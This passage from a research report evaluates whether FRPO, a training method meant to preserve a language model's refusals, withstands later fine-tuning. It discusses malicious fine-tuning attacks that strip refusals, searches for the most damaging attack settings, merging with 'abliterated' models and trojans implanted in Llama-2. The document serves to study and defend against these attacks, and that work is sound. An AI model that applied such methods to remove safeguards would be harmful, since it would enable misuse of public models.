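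By that standard, the fairest comparison would be TamperBench's two harmless attacks. With the most damaging settings found in a search, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on them, so FRPO would have room to improve on it. CRL averaged 0.26, so a defence can help in these cases even if it is nearly useless against deliberate attacks. This reply is a good one for a developer who fine-tunes on GSM8K and wants to keep the refusals. Accepting it also means giving up part of the original aim of withstanding any later task or algorithm, because some of the people who fine-tune a public model will want to remove the refusals.

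A second reply is that FRPO works differently from the defences that failed. Booster, TAR and CRL try to obstruct harmful updates or rearrange internal states, while FRPO uses reinforcement learning to make low-reward responses rarer. A fault in TAR, such as its dependence on unstable early steps, may therefore not appear in FRPO. However, the defences in TamperBench also differ considerably, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen recent defences in *A Few Steps Further*. They conclude that each is built around a limited model of the attacker and that the resistance they measured mostly did not last. FRPO's limit is a KL radius, which is more general than a list of simulated attacks, but nobody can enforce it after release.

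FRPO's mechanism also suggests which attacks it might resist. Suppose the model's probability p of complying with a harmful request is the standard logistic function of a single parameter, which training adjusts by following the gradient. Reinforcement learning that rewards compliance can reinforce it only when the model complies, so its gradient is p(1 − p), which is tiny when compliance is rare. SFT supplies the compliant answers, so its gradient is 1 − p, which is close to its maximum in that case.

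In this simplified model, lowering the initial compliance rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 makes reinforcement learning take about 90 times as long to reach 50% compliance, while supervised fine-tuning takes only about 1.8 times as long. A real network can change in many more ways, and FRPO may alter more than the initial rate. But if FRPO mainly makes compliance rarer, it could look very robust against a reinforcement learning attack and still fail quickly under supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, which was among the most effective attacks in TamperBench.

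## Robustness trained on one kind of perturbation and tested on another

FRPO trains a model to withstand changes in its policy. Other methods train a network to withstand small changes to its weights, internal activations or inputs. Researchers have tested some of these networks on kinds of change absent from their training, and the results give indirect evidence about how far FRPO's protection might extend.

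### Small changes to the weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small change:

minimise over θ:  max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

Here θ is the weights, L the training loss and ε a change to the weights. The length of ε, ‖ε‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so this ρ is a distance between weights, not FRPO's KL radius. Finding the worst ε exactly would be slow, so SAM approximates it with one step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training. FRPO has a similar worst-case objective, but over nearby policies instead of nearby weights.

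Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used SAM during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and measured what the models forgot later. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, and pretraining has nearly minimised the loss, then

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ. For the same movement, lower curvature means less forgetting. Nobody knows the direction of later fine-tuning in advance, and the approximation can fail for large changes, so Watts and colleagues had to test whether SAM would help.

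They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters, some with SAM and some with AdamW, a standard optimiser. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets covering code, mathematics, instructions and music, at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, and compared models that had reached the same loss on the new task. For the 60-million-parameter models with the longest pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 in models pretrained with AdamW and about 0.1 in those pretrained with SAM. SAM helped least on the instruction data, probably because it was the most similar to the pretraining data.

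The benefit also extended far beyond the radius of 0.05 within which SAM perturbs the weights during training. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, a single AdamW step can move the weights about 60 times that far. Each step can change a weight by about the learning rate, so at 0.0004, the rate Watts and colleagues used to study curvature, one step across 60 million weights can cover a distance of about 3. They found that SAM had lowered the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning took, which explains the benefit better than the worst-case objective does.

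Raising the peak learning rate in pretraining, or shortening the final period in which it falls, also reduced forgetting, though neither method uses an explicit neighbourhood. A method can therefore make a model more robust to changes that no guarantee covers, and FRPO may do the same at large KL distances.

In a larger test, Watts and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion tokens with either SAM or the standard optimiser. SAM reduced the loss of general ability from later fine-tuning by 31% and 22% for two mathematics datasets and by 35% for instruction data. They report no improvement for music in their conclusion, although they claim greater robustness on all four datasets earlier in the paper. SAM also reduced the loss from quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, by 40%.

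This is good evidence that robustness can extend to datasets and learning rates the training was not designed for. However, all the fine-tuning was supervised, without adapters such as LoRA, and the experiments measured general ability, not refusals. Better retention of general ability could help an attacker, because the model would stay capable after more attacks. Protecting refusals would probably require using SAM, or a similar method, in the stage of training that teaches the model to refuse.

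### Noise, pruning and quantisation in agents

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two tasks that take many steps, simulated household chores and, separately, online shopping. When they removed 20% of the channels in the ordinary version's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, its success rate at shopping fell from 57% to 2%.

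Their definition of robustness concerns a random perturbation ξ of size at most δ. A policy is robust if

Pr[ J(π^ξ) ≥ J̄ − ε ] ≥ 1 − β

J(π^ξ) is the perturbed policy's expected reward, and J̄ is that reward averaged over all perturbations. The probability that the reward falls more than ε below this average must be at most β. Unlike FRPO's worst-case objective, this definition allows rare failures.

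The definition also compares each perturbed policy with the perturbed average, not with the original policy, so an agent that failed completely under every perturbation would count as perfectly robust. The formal result is therefore about consistency across perturbations, and only the experiments show how much of its ability the agent keeps.

Wang and colleagues trained agents with a method they call SPrPO, which multiplies the signals in feed-forward channels by random factors close to 1, using less noise in the channels where noise affects the training objective most. They tested the agents with this noise and with other kinds of damage. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

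| Change after training | Shopping, ordinary | Shopping, SPrPO | Chores, ordinary | Chores, SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 60.0% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Random noise in channels | 18.7% | 30.1% | 65.0% | 75.9% |
| 5% of channels dropped at random | 12.2% | 20.9% | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| 20% of channels pruned | 2.3% | 12.4% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
| Weights rounded to 6 bits | 45.2% | 55.7% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
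| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.6% | 8.2% | 47.8% | 48.1% |

SPrPO's advantage carried over to dropping, pruning and 6-bit rounding, but disappeared at 4 bits. Some of the advantage existed before any damage, since the SPrPO agent led by 4.3 points on the chores both undamaged and at 6 bits. The shopping result is better evidence of robustness, because SPrPO kept 93% of its original success rate at 6 bits, compared with 79% for ordinary training.

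These tests may not be fully held out. Wang and colleagues compared several SPrPO settings on the shopping task, using the same kinds of damage as in the final test, and the settings they adopted did best. With half as much noise in training, the agent scored 39.5% at 6 bits, worse than the ordinary agent. If Wang and colleagues chose their settings from this comparison, the results overstate how well SPrPO would handle a kind of damage that nobody had tried.

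Two simpler methods, one that added equal noise to all channels and one that adapted SAM to perturb channels instead of weights, had lower success rates on shopping than ordinary training under every kind of damage in the main comparison. But the SAM version had the highest success rate of any method on the chores at 4 bits, at 59.6%. A ranking of methods under one kind of change may therefore not hold under another. A similar loss of undamaged performance occurs elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that training against adversaries tends to produce more robust policies with lower returns.

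### Changes to internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. Of the methods here, its stated purpose is closest to the question about FRPO. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, wanted to fix failures that developers had not found. If f is the first part of the network and g the rest, LAT solves

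minimise over θ:  Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i )

where x_i is an input, y_i the correct output and δ_i the perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training adds δ_i to the input instead. Casper and colleagues reasoned that an input that triggers a rare failure may be very hard to find, while an internal state that produces the same failure may be easier to reach. They did not expect anyone to attack the activations directly. The perturbations stand in for unknown problems.

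They first implanted trojans, hidden behaviours activated by a particular trigger, to create failures that the later training would not target. They then trained the networks on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random changes to activations, and measured performance on normal data, on kinds of attack not used in training and on the trojans.

LAT's advantage was largest for images. Against 18 held-out kinds of attack, it improved the trade-off between normal accuracy and robustness by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, measured by the area under the curve of best results. Ordinary adversarial training left most networks less robust to the held-out attacks than they were before it. For a text classifier, LAT's advantage on the same measure was only about 1%.

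For text generation, the results depended on the training data. Casper and colleagues implanted the same trojans in Llama-2-7b-chat in two experiments with different training sets. LAT removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training in one experiment and worse in the other. In some runs, all three kinds of training entrenched a trojan. A developer who could not test for the trojan would not know whether training had removed or entrenched it.

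LAT's performance also depends on which layer it perturbs. Casper and colleagues chose the layer for good normal and robust performance, so their tests may have influenced the design. Someone preparing for an unknown failure could not choose the layer that way.

Casper et al. left targeted perturbations, which aim to produce a specific harmful output, to future work on latent adversarial training (LAT). Later researchers developed them, as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes. Targeting suits refusal training because developers know which behaviour they want to prevent, even if they cannot list every way of causing it. But resisting perturbed activations is different from resisting changed weights, and Casper et al. did not test whether LAT's effects survive further fine-tuning. T-Vaccine, which also perturbs hidden states during training,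 did not withstand the malicious fine-tuning in TamperBench.

### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

Researchers have studied this kind of transfer longest in image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training trains the network on such pictures. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of attack and arranged the results in a grid, with training attacks in the rows and test attacks in the columns. Three of the attacks each limit the size of the pixel changes in a different way. The others warp the image, alter its compressed form, or add fog, snow or patterned noise. Casper's 18 attacks come from a later version of this collection.

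Each classifier gets a score for each attack, based on its accuracy at six attack strengths. A score of 100 means it matches the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks, none of which were used in training these classifiers. L∞ attacks limit the largest change to any pixel value, and L2 attacks limit the overall change to the image.

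| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Score on the L∞ attack | Mean score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, size 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues found that training against one attack raised the mean score against others from 14.0 to as much as 50.7, about half of what training on each attack directly would achieve. Adding more attacks to the training did not easily improve that score.

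Training against larger L∞ changes improved the L∞ score up to size 16, but the mean score on the other attacks was already falling. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would choose size 16 and get a classifier that did worse against unfamiliar attacks than the one trained at size 4. The same could happen with FRPO's λ, which Sabbaghi and colleagues tuned on particular kinds of fine-tuning.

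A weak test attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. A classifier trained against L2 changes seemed well protected against slight warping, but its accuracy collapsed under stronger warping. Testing Booster only on TamperBench's weakened attack would have misled developers in the same way.

### When robustness extends to a larger set

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) define "unforeseen" precisely in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Let S(x) be the versions of an image x that training prepares for, and T(x) the versions an attacker can produce. If T(x) lies inside S(x), the attack is foreseen, and its worst-case loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss over S(x). If T(x) contains all of S(x) and more, the attack is unforeseen.

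For policies, this means fine-tuning counts as foreseen if it stays within FRPO's KL limit, even if the method is new, and as unforeseen if it goes beyond that limit.

For unforeseen attacks, Dai and colleagues bound the extra loss. They split the classifier into a part h that turns the image into features and a part g that turns features into a label. The variation, V(h,T), is the average over images of the largest distance between the features of any two versions in T(x). The worst version in S(x) and the worst in T(x) both belong to T(x), so on average their features differ by at most V(h,T). If g changes by at most σ per unit of feature distance, and the loss by at most ℓ per unit of change in g's output, then

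L_T − L_S ≤ ℓ · σ · V(h,T)

where L_T and L_S are the expected worst-case losses over the two sets.

Developers cannot calculate V(h,T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that some function of the variation over S limits the variation over T, because developers can measure and reduce the variation over S during training. They penalised variation over S and report better robustness to unforeseen attacks on three image datasets. Adding the penalty to one existing defence improved accuracy by 21% against attacks based on a measure of how similar images look to people.

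FRPO would need a similar assumption to limit the loss on harmful requests that its training prompts do not represent. The assumption would have to link changes on the training prompts to changes on those requests.

### Why fine-tuning is a harder test

An image attack changes one input, not the network. The attacker can search hard for the best change, but only within a fixed limit, because the picture must still look like the same object. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can change the response to every prompt. Its only natural limit is that the model must remain useful, and the TamperBench attacks show that this still leaves attackers a wide range of possible changes.

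An attacker can also keep fine-tuning until the model complies. Suppose a method like SAM reduced the relevant curvature by 80%. In the approximation used by Watts and colleagues, the weights could then move √5 (about 2.2) times as far before causing the same damage. This could be enough for a developer who fine-tunes on GSM8K and stops when the model does arithmetic well, but an attacker who measures compliance directly can train past that distance, or change the data and try again.

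The experiments with SAM and SPrPO are closer to the developer's case, because the new tasks, the rounding and the pruning were not aimed at the abilities being measured. They give some reason to expect robustness to extend to other ordinary fine-tuning. The image attacks are a better guide to attack-style fine-tuning, because they search for failures. Protection against the image attacks was only partial, even with a fixed limit on the attacker.

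## How to test transfer to unanticipated adaptation

Kang and colleagues tested each image classifier on attacks left out of its training to measure how far its robustness transferred. FRPO needs a similar test. Its widest published test covers 48 settings, but all of them use SFT on Alpaca or GSM8K, and Sabbaghi and colleagues also used Alpaca to choose λ. In a better experiment, FRPO's designers would fix λ and every other training choice before a second team chose the fine-tuning.

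### Matching the base policies

The designers train two copies of the reference model π_ref, one with FRPO and one with GRPO, using the same prompts and rewards. The two resulting base policies need to have equal reward before fine-tuning, because a policy that started higher could lose just as much reward as the other and still finish ahead. They also need to be the same KL distance from π_ref, since FRPO policies that move farther from it tend to be more robust. Sabbaghi and colleagues adjusted β until every policy was about 0.1 nats per token from π_ref, and the designers can do the same.

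The designers should match the safety and helpfulness rewards separately. In the original training runs, GRPO finished with a very slightly higher safety reward and FRPO with a higher reward on harmless prompts. Matching only the combined average could hide a difference in refusals.

The designers should not match the policies on how rarely each begins to comply with a harmful request. FRPO may work by making compliance rarer than ordinary tests can detect, and matching them would remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure. To test this explanation, the designers could train a third base policy with GRPO for longer, until its compliance was as rare as under FRPO. If it kept its refusals through fine-tuning as well as the FRPO policy did, developers could get the same benefit without FRPO's objective.

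Each method also needs several base policies trained from different random seeds. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models on competition math problems and then fine-tuned them to write code. Accuracy on the math problems after fine-tuning was 64.5% at λ = 2, 53.6% at 0.5, 59.3% at 0.2 and 54.6% at 0.1. The theory does not predict the dip at 0.5. Each figure is an average over three fine-tuning runs, with a reported spread of 2 to 4 points, but repeating only the fine-tuning does not measure the variation that comes from training the base policy. Chance is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between λ = 2 and GRPO, which scored 42.3%, but it could easily explain a gap of 5 points, so five base policies per method would be a sensible minimum.

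### Choosing λ and freezing it

The designers choose λ by fine-tuning candidate policies and measuring how much reward each one keeps. They should declare in advance which fine-tuning procedures they will use for this. This development set should include procedures that have already influenced FRPO, such as SFT on Alpaca and GSM8K. It should also include reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback, a collection of varied and often complex requests, because Sabbaghi and colleagues compared several values of λ there too.

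GRPO should get as much tuning as FRPO. If the designers try seven values of λ and keep the best, but train GRPO with only one configuration, FRPO gains an advantage from chance alone. They could put the same effort into tuning GRPO's learning rate and number of passes over the data.

The designers then publish λ and every other setting. The second team, which has kept its held-out procedures secret until now, runs them once. If the designers change FRPO after seeing the results, those procedures become part of the development set, and the next version must be tested on new ones.

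The second team also has to keep procedures that give bad results. Sabbaghi and colleagues used LoRA for every model in the code fine-tuning because they had found that updating all the weights caused a large drop in mathematical accuracy. This was reasonable for comparing values of λ, but some developers will update all the weights, and a transfer test should show what happens when they do.

### How people adapt models in practice

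The ordinary procedures in the held-out set should resemble what developers really do, and the documentation of fine-tuning services is one guide to that. OpenAI lists three methods for adapting its models: SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the customer supplies a program that grades each response. Customers can set the batch size, the number of passes through the data and a multiplier for the learning rate, and OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* has a section on using DPO together with SFT. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company is winding the service down and no longer accepts new users, but the three methods are still a good starting list because anyone with a model's weights can use them.

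*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed download records up to August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Annotators labelled 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. The table gives the share of 2025 downloads that went to models made with each method.

| Method | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
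| Quantisation | 12.2% |
| LoRA and similar methods | 8.8% |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 6.5% |
| RLHF | 4.1% |
| Merging | 1.3% |

These shares include image and audio models, and the original developers probably did much of the RLHF themselves. The shares are a rough guide to which procedures the test should include. Quantisation should clearly be included, but FRPO's published experiments cover neither quantisation nor merging, which combines the weights of several models.

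People also adapt models that someone else has already adapted. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million Hugging Face models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Their counts imply that 191,072 models were fine-tuned from a recorded parent, and that 40,922 of these (21%) had a parent that was itself fine-tuned from another model. About 6% had been through at least three stages of fine-tuning, and some lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations. Some chains probably begin with a company turning its own pretrained model into a chat model, so the share of chat models that people adapt repeatedly may be lower. But repeated fine-tuning is common enough that a test with only one stage would miss a real use.

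LoRA also varies more in practice than in the FRPO experiments. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) describes 958 adapters that users uploaded for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which differ in rank (the setting that determines the size of the added matrices) and in which parts of the network they change. FRPO's 48 settings used only ranks 16 and 32. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), people who adapt Llama 3 overwhelmingly use adapters such as LoRA, so the held-out set should contain more LoRA runs than full fine-tuning runs.

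*When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, finds that questions about fine-tuning concentrate on smaller models, which need less hardware. Users ask about adapting models for purposes such as working in new languages and reading handwriting. The 7-billion-parameter models in the FRPO experiments are therefore a reasonable size to test, but mathematics and everyday instructions cover a narrow range of tasks.

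### Building the held-out set

*The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, finds adapted models through a Hugging Face tag that identifies the parent model, and keeps those with more than five downloads. To sample procedures at random, the second team could list the reference model's adapted versions in the same way, draw some and repeat their fine-tuning on both base policies. The survey leaves out copies, often quantised, that people have repackaged to run on their own computers, so the team would have to sample quantisation methods separately.

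The sample would still miss many adapted models. Fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name their parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, and companies do not publish every model they adapt. The descriptions can also lack detail. Laufer and colleagues found that adapted models' descriptions are on average about half as long as their parents', and that software appears to have generated about 30% of these shorter descriptions. If a description omits the learning rate or the LoRA rank, the team can draw a value from those that other developers report.

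Random draws show how FRPO performs on typical procedures, but each draw may differ from the development set in several ways at once. The team should therefore add runs that change one thing at a time, such as DPO on a familiar dataset. The table lists suggestions for what to hold out.

| What varies | Development set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Alpaca, GSM8K, UltraFeedback | New languages, medicine, finance, tool use |
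| Objective | SFT, reinforcement learning for helpfulness | DPO, reinforcement learning with a program as grader |
| Weights | All weights, or LoRA at ranks 16 and 32 | LoRA with other ranks and in other parts of the network |
| Learning rate and duration | The range in the FRPO experiments | Values outside that range, longer runs |
| Stages | One | Two or three, such as SFT followed by DPO |
| Later changes | None | Merging, quantisation |
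| Purpose | Harmless | Attack-style fine-tuning |

New datasets need to contain tasks the model can't already do well. Otherwise, fine-tuning may barely change it, and both base policies will look robust. Luo and colleagues chose tasks using three checks that would also work here: the dataset was recent, the model gave the correct answers a low probability, and its accuracy before training was low.

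To test merging, the team can average the weights of each base policy with those of a public model fine-tuned from the same reference model. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used 12 public fine-tuned models for each base model. Its lists for two Llama models each include an "abliterated" version, which someone has deliberately modified to remove refusals. Merging with such a model belongs with the attacks rather than with ordinary adaptation, such as merging with a coding model.

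For attack-style fine-tuning, the team should use the attacks and data already in TamperBench instead of creating new ones. It should run the attacks on machines with restricted access, publish the scores but not the harmful responses, and delete the attacked models afterwards.

### What to measure during each run

The team should save the adapted policy at regular intervals, because the ranking can change during a run. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Alpaca, the GRPO models had the highest safety reward while the KL distance was still small, but fell behind as it grew. A developer who stopped early might therefore have done slightly better with GRPO, but a measurement taken only at the end of the run would not show this.

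At each checkpoint, the team measures safety on harmful prompts not used in training or to choose λ. It also tests the new task, general ability and whether the model refuses harmless requests. It should use more than one safety test. Hossain and colleagues found that increases in StrongREJECT scores correlated at 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests, so a small advantage on one test might not appear on the others.

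The team also measures KL(Q ‖ π) separately on harmful prompts and on prompts from the new task. It samples responses from the adapted policy Q and, at every token, compares the full next-token probabilities of Q and π. From these comparisons, it computes the KL for the whole response, the average per token, and the total over the first few tokens.

The team should report response length too, because longer answers dilute the per-token average. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that responses grew longer during reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback, and that answers to harmful prompts became more detailed.

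With these measurements, the team can compare FRPO and GRPO in three ways. Comparing them after identical fine-tuning shows what a developer would get. Comparing them at the same score on the new task shows whether FRPO keeps its refusals only because it learns the task more slowly. Slower learning doesn't seem to be the reason with GSM8K, where the fine-tuned Mistral models reached 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. Comparing them at equal KL tests whether FRPO makes a policy more robust to the same amount of change.

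### Comparing procedures at equal KL

The same data can show whether KL is the right measure of distance. For each base policy, the team plots safety reward against whole-response KL on harmful prompts, with a separate line for each procedure. If KL determines how much safety reward a policy loses, the lines should lie close together.

Suppose instead that at 10 nats the reward is 0.9 after SFT and 0.4 after DPO. Good results with SFT would then be a poor predictor of results with DPO. This would not contradict FRPO's theorem, which only sets a minimum.

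To decide whether the procedures' results are close enough to a single curve, the team can leave out one procedure at a time, fit a curve to the others and predict the omitted results. If the errors are about as large as the differences between repeated runs of the same procedure, a single curve is adequate. If the curve consistently overestimates the model's reward after DPO, then DPO does more damage per nat than the other procedures. The team should make these predictions only at distances that the other procedures also reached, because a curve fitted to LoRA runs that end at 3 nats doesn't show what happens at 30.

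The lines might lie close together for KL over the first five tokens but not for KL over the whole response. That would suggest that the first-five-token KL is a better distance for future versions of FRPO. The team should decide which distances to try before looking at the results, because if it tries enough of them, the lines will probably lie close together for one by chance.

### Searching for damaging settings

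An attacker can try many settings and keep the best, so testing one setting per attack would understate the risk. The team can copy TamperBench's search over 40 settings, including its limit on how much ability a model can lose, which excludes models too damaged to be dangerous.

Hossain and colleagues measured ability with MMLU-Pro alone, but it seems to be a fair guide to other abilities. When a model lost at least 10% of its MMLU-Pro score, it also lost at least 10% on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding in 79% to 89% of cases. Allowing a 20% loss led to more harmful models, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so the team should report the worst result at several limits on this loss.

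It should also repeat the search for every base policy, as Hossain and colleagues did for each defended model. Suppose the most damaging setting for the GRPO policy gives it a StrongREJECT score of 0.85 but gives the FRPO policy only 0.40. FRPO would appear to reduce the harm by 0.45. But if a new search found a setting that raised the FRPO policy's score to 0.80, the real reduction would be only 0.05.

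The highest of 40 scores is partly luck, so the team should rerun the chosen setting with new seeds and new harmful prompts. With six attacks and five base policies per method, the full search would take 2,400 fine-tuning runs. A team with less computing power could search on one or two base policies per method and reuse the most damaging settings on the others.

Testing ordinary fine-tuning requires a different search for settings. A developer who wants better arithmetic chooses the settings that give the best arithmetic, usually without checking refusals. The team should choose settings the same way and measure safety only afterward.

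### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the team tests n ordinary procedures and FRPO passes every time. It must have defined a failure beforehand, for example as complying with more than 5% of harmful requests. If a randomly drawn procedure causes a failure with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

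(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. By the exact formula, ten passes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. With 48 out of 48 the limit is 6%, and with 300 out of 300 it is 1%.

FRPO's 48 settings could not support a limit of 6% even if the model had passed on every one. They combine a few learning rates, durations and types of update on just two datasets, and settings that share a dataset are likely to pass or fail together. A standard correction for clustered samples gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

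effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · c)

Here m is the number of settings per dataset, and c is the correlation between the results of two settings on the same dataset. With 24 settings on each dataset and a correlation of 0.1, the 48 settings are equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 19%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 4, and the limit rises to 54%. Because all 48 settings use SFT, they set no limit on failures under DPO.

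Adding datasets therefore provides more information than adding learning rates. If results from runs on the same dataset have a correlation of 0.5, 60 runs on two datasets provide about as much information as 4 independent runs, while 60 runs spread evenly over 30 datasets provide as much as 40.

The 3/n rule covers only procedures drawn at random from the same population, and attackers don't choose theirs that way. If 6% of settings defeated FRPO, even an attacker choosing at random would find at least one of them within 40 tries 92% of the time. A search that learns from each result would probably need fewer tries. For attacks, the team should therefore report the worst result it found and how many tries that took, instead of a failure rate.

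### What each result would mean

Several of these outcomes could occur together. In every row, FRPO's advantage means that it keeps more of its safety reward than GRPO does.

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| FRPO has an advantage on held-out ordinary procedures and under a full attack search | Protection transfers widely, at least to the kinds of adaptation in the test |
| FRPO helps with ordinary fine-tuning but not with attacks | It is useful to developers who want to keep the refusals, but does not make public weights safe from misuse |
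| FRPO delays the loss but does not prevent it | It helps developers who stop early and raises the cost of an attack; the extra steps or tries measure how much |
| FRPO helps only on the development set | The choice of λ suits those procedures, and the protection does not transfer |
| FRPO has an advantage after identical fine-tuning but not at equal scores on the new task | The FRPO policy keeps more because it learns more slowly |
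| The GRPO policy with longer training does as well as FRPO | Rarer compliance explains the benefit, and developers can get it without FRPO |
| All procedures follow one curve at equal KL | KL is a good distance, and measuring it can help predict the effect of a new procedure |
| Ordinary procedures share a curve but attacks fall below it | KL can help predict the effects of ordinary fine-tuning but understates the damage from attacks |
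| Each procedure follows its own curve | KL is a poor guide, and developers have to test each new kind of adaptation |
| FRPO's advantage disappears after merging or quantisation | Developers need to test the final version of a model, not only the fine-tuned one |
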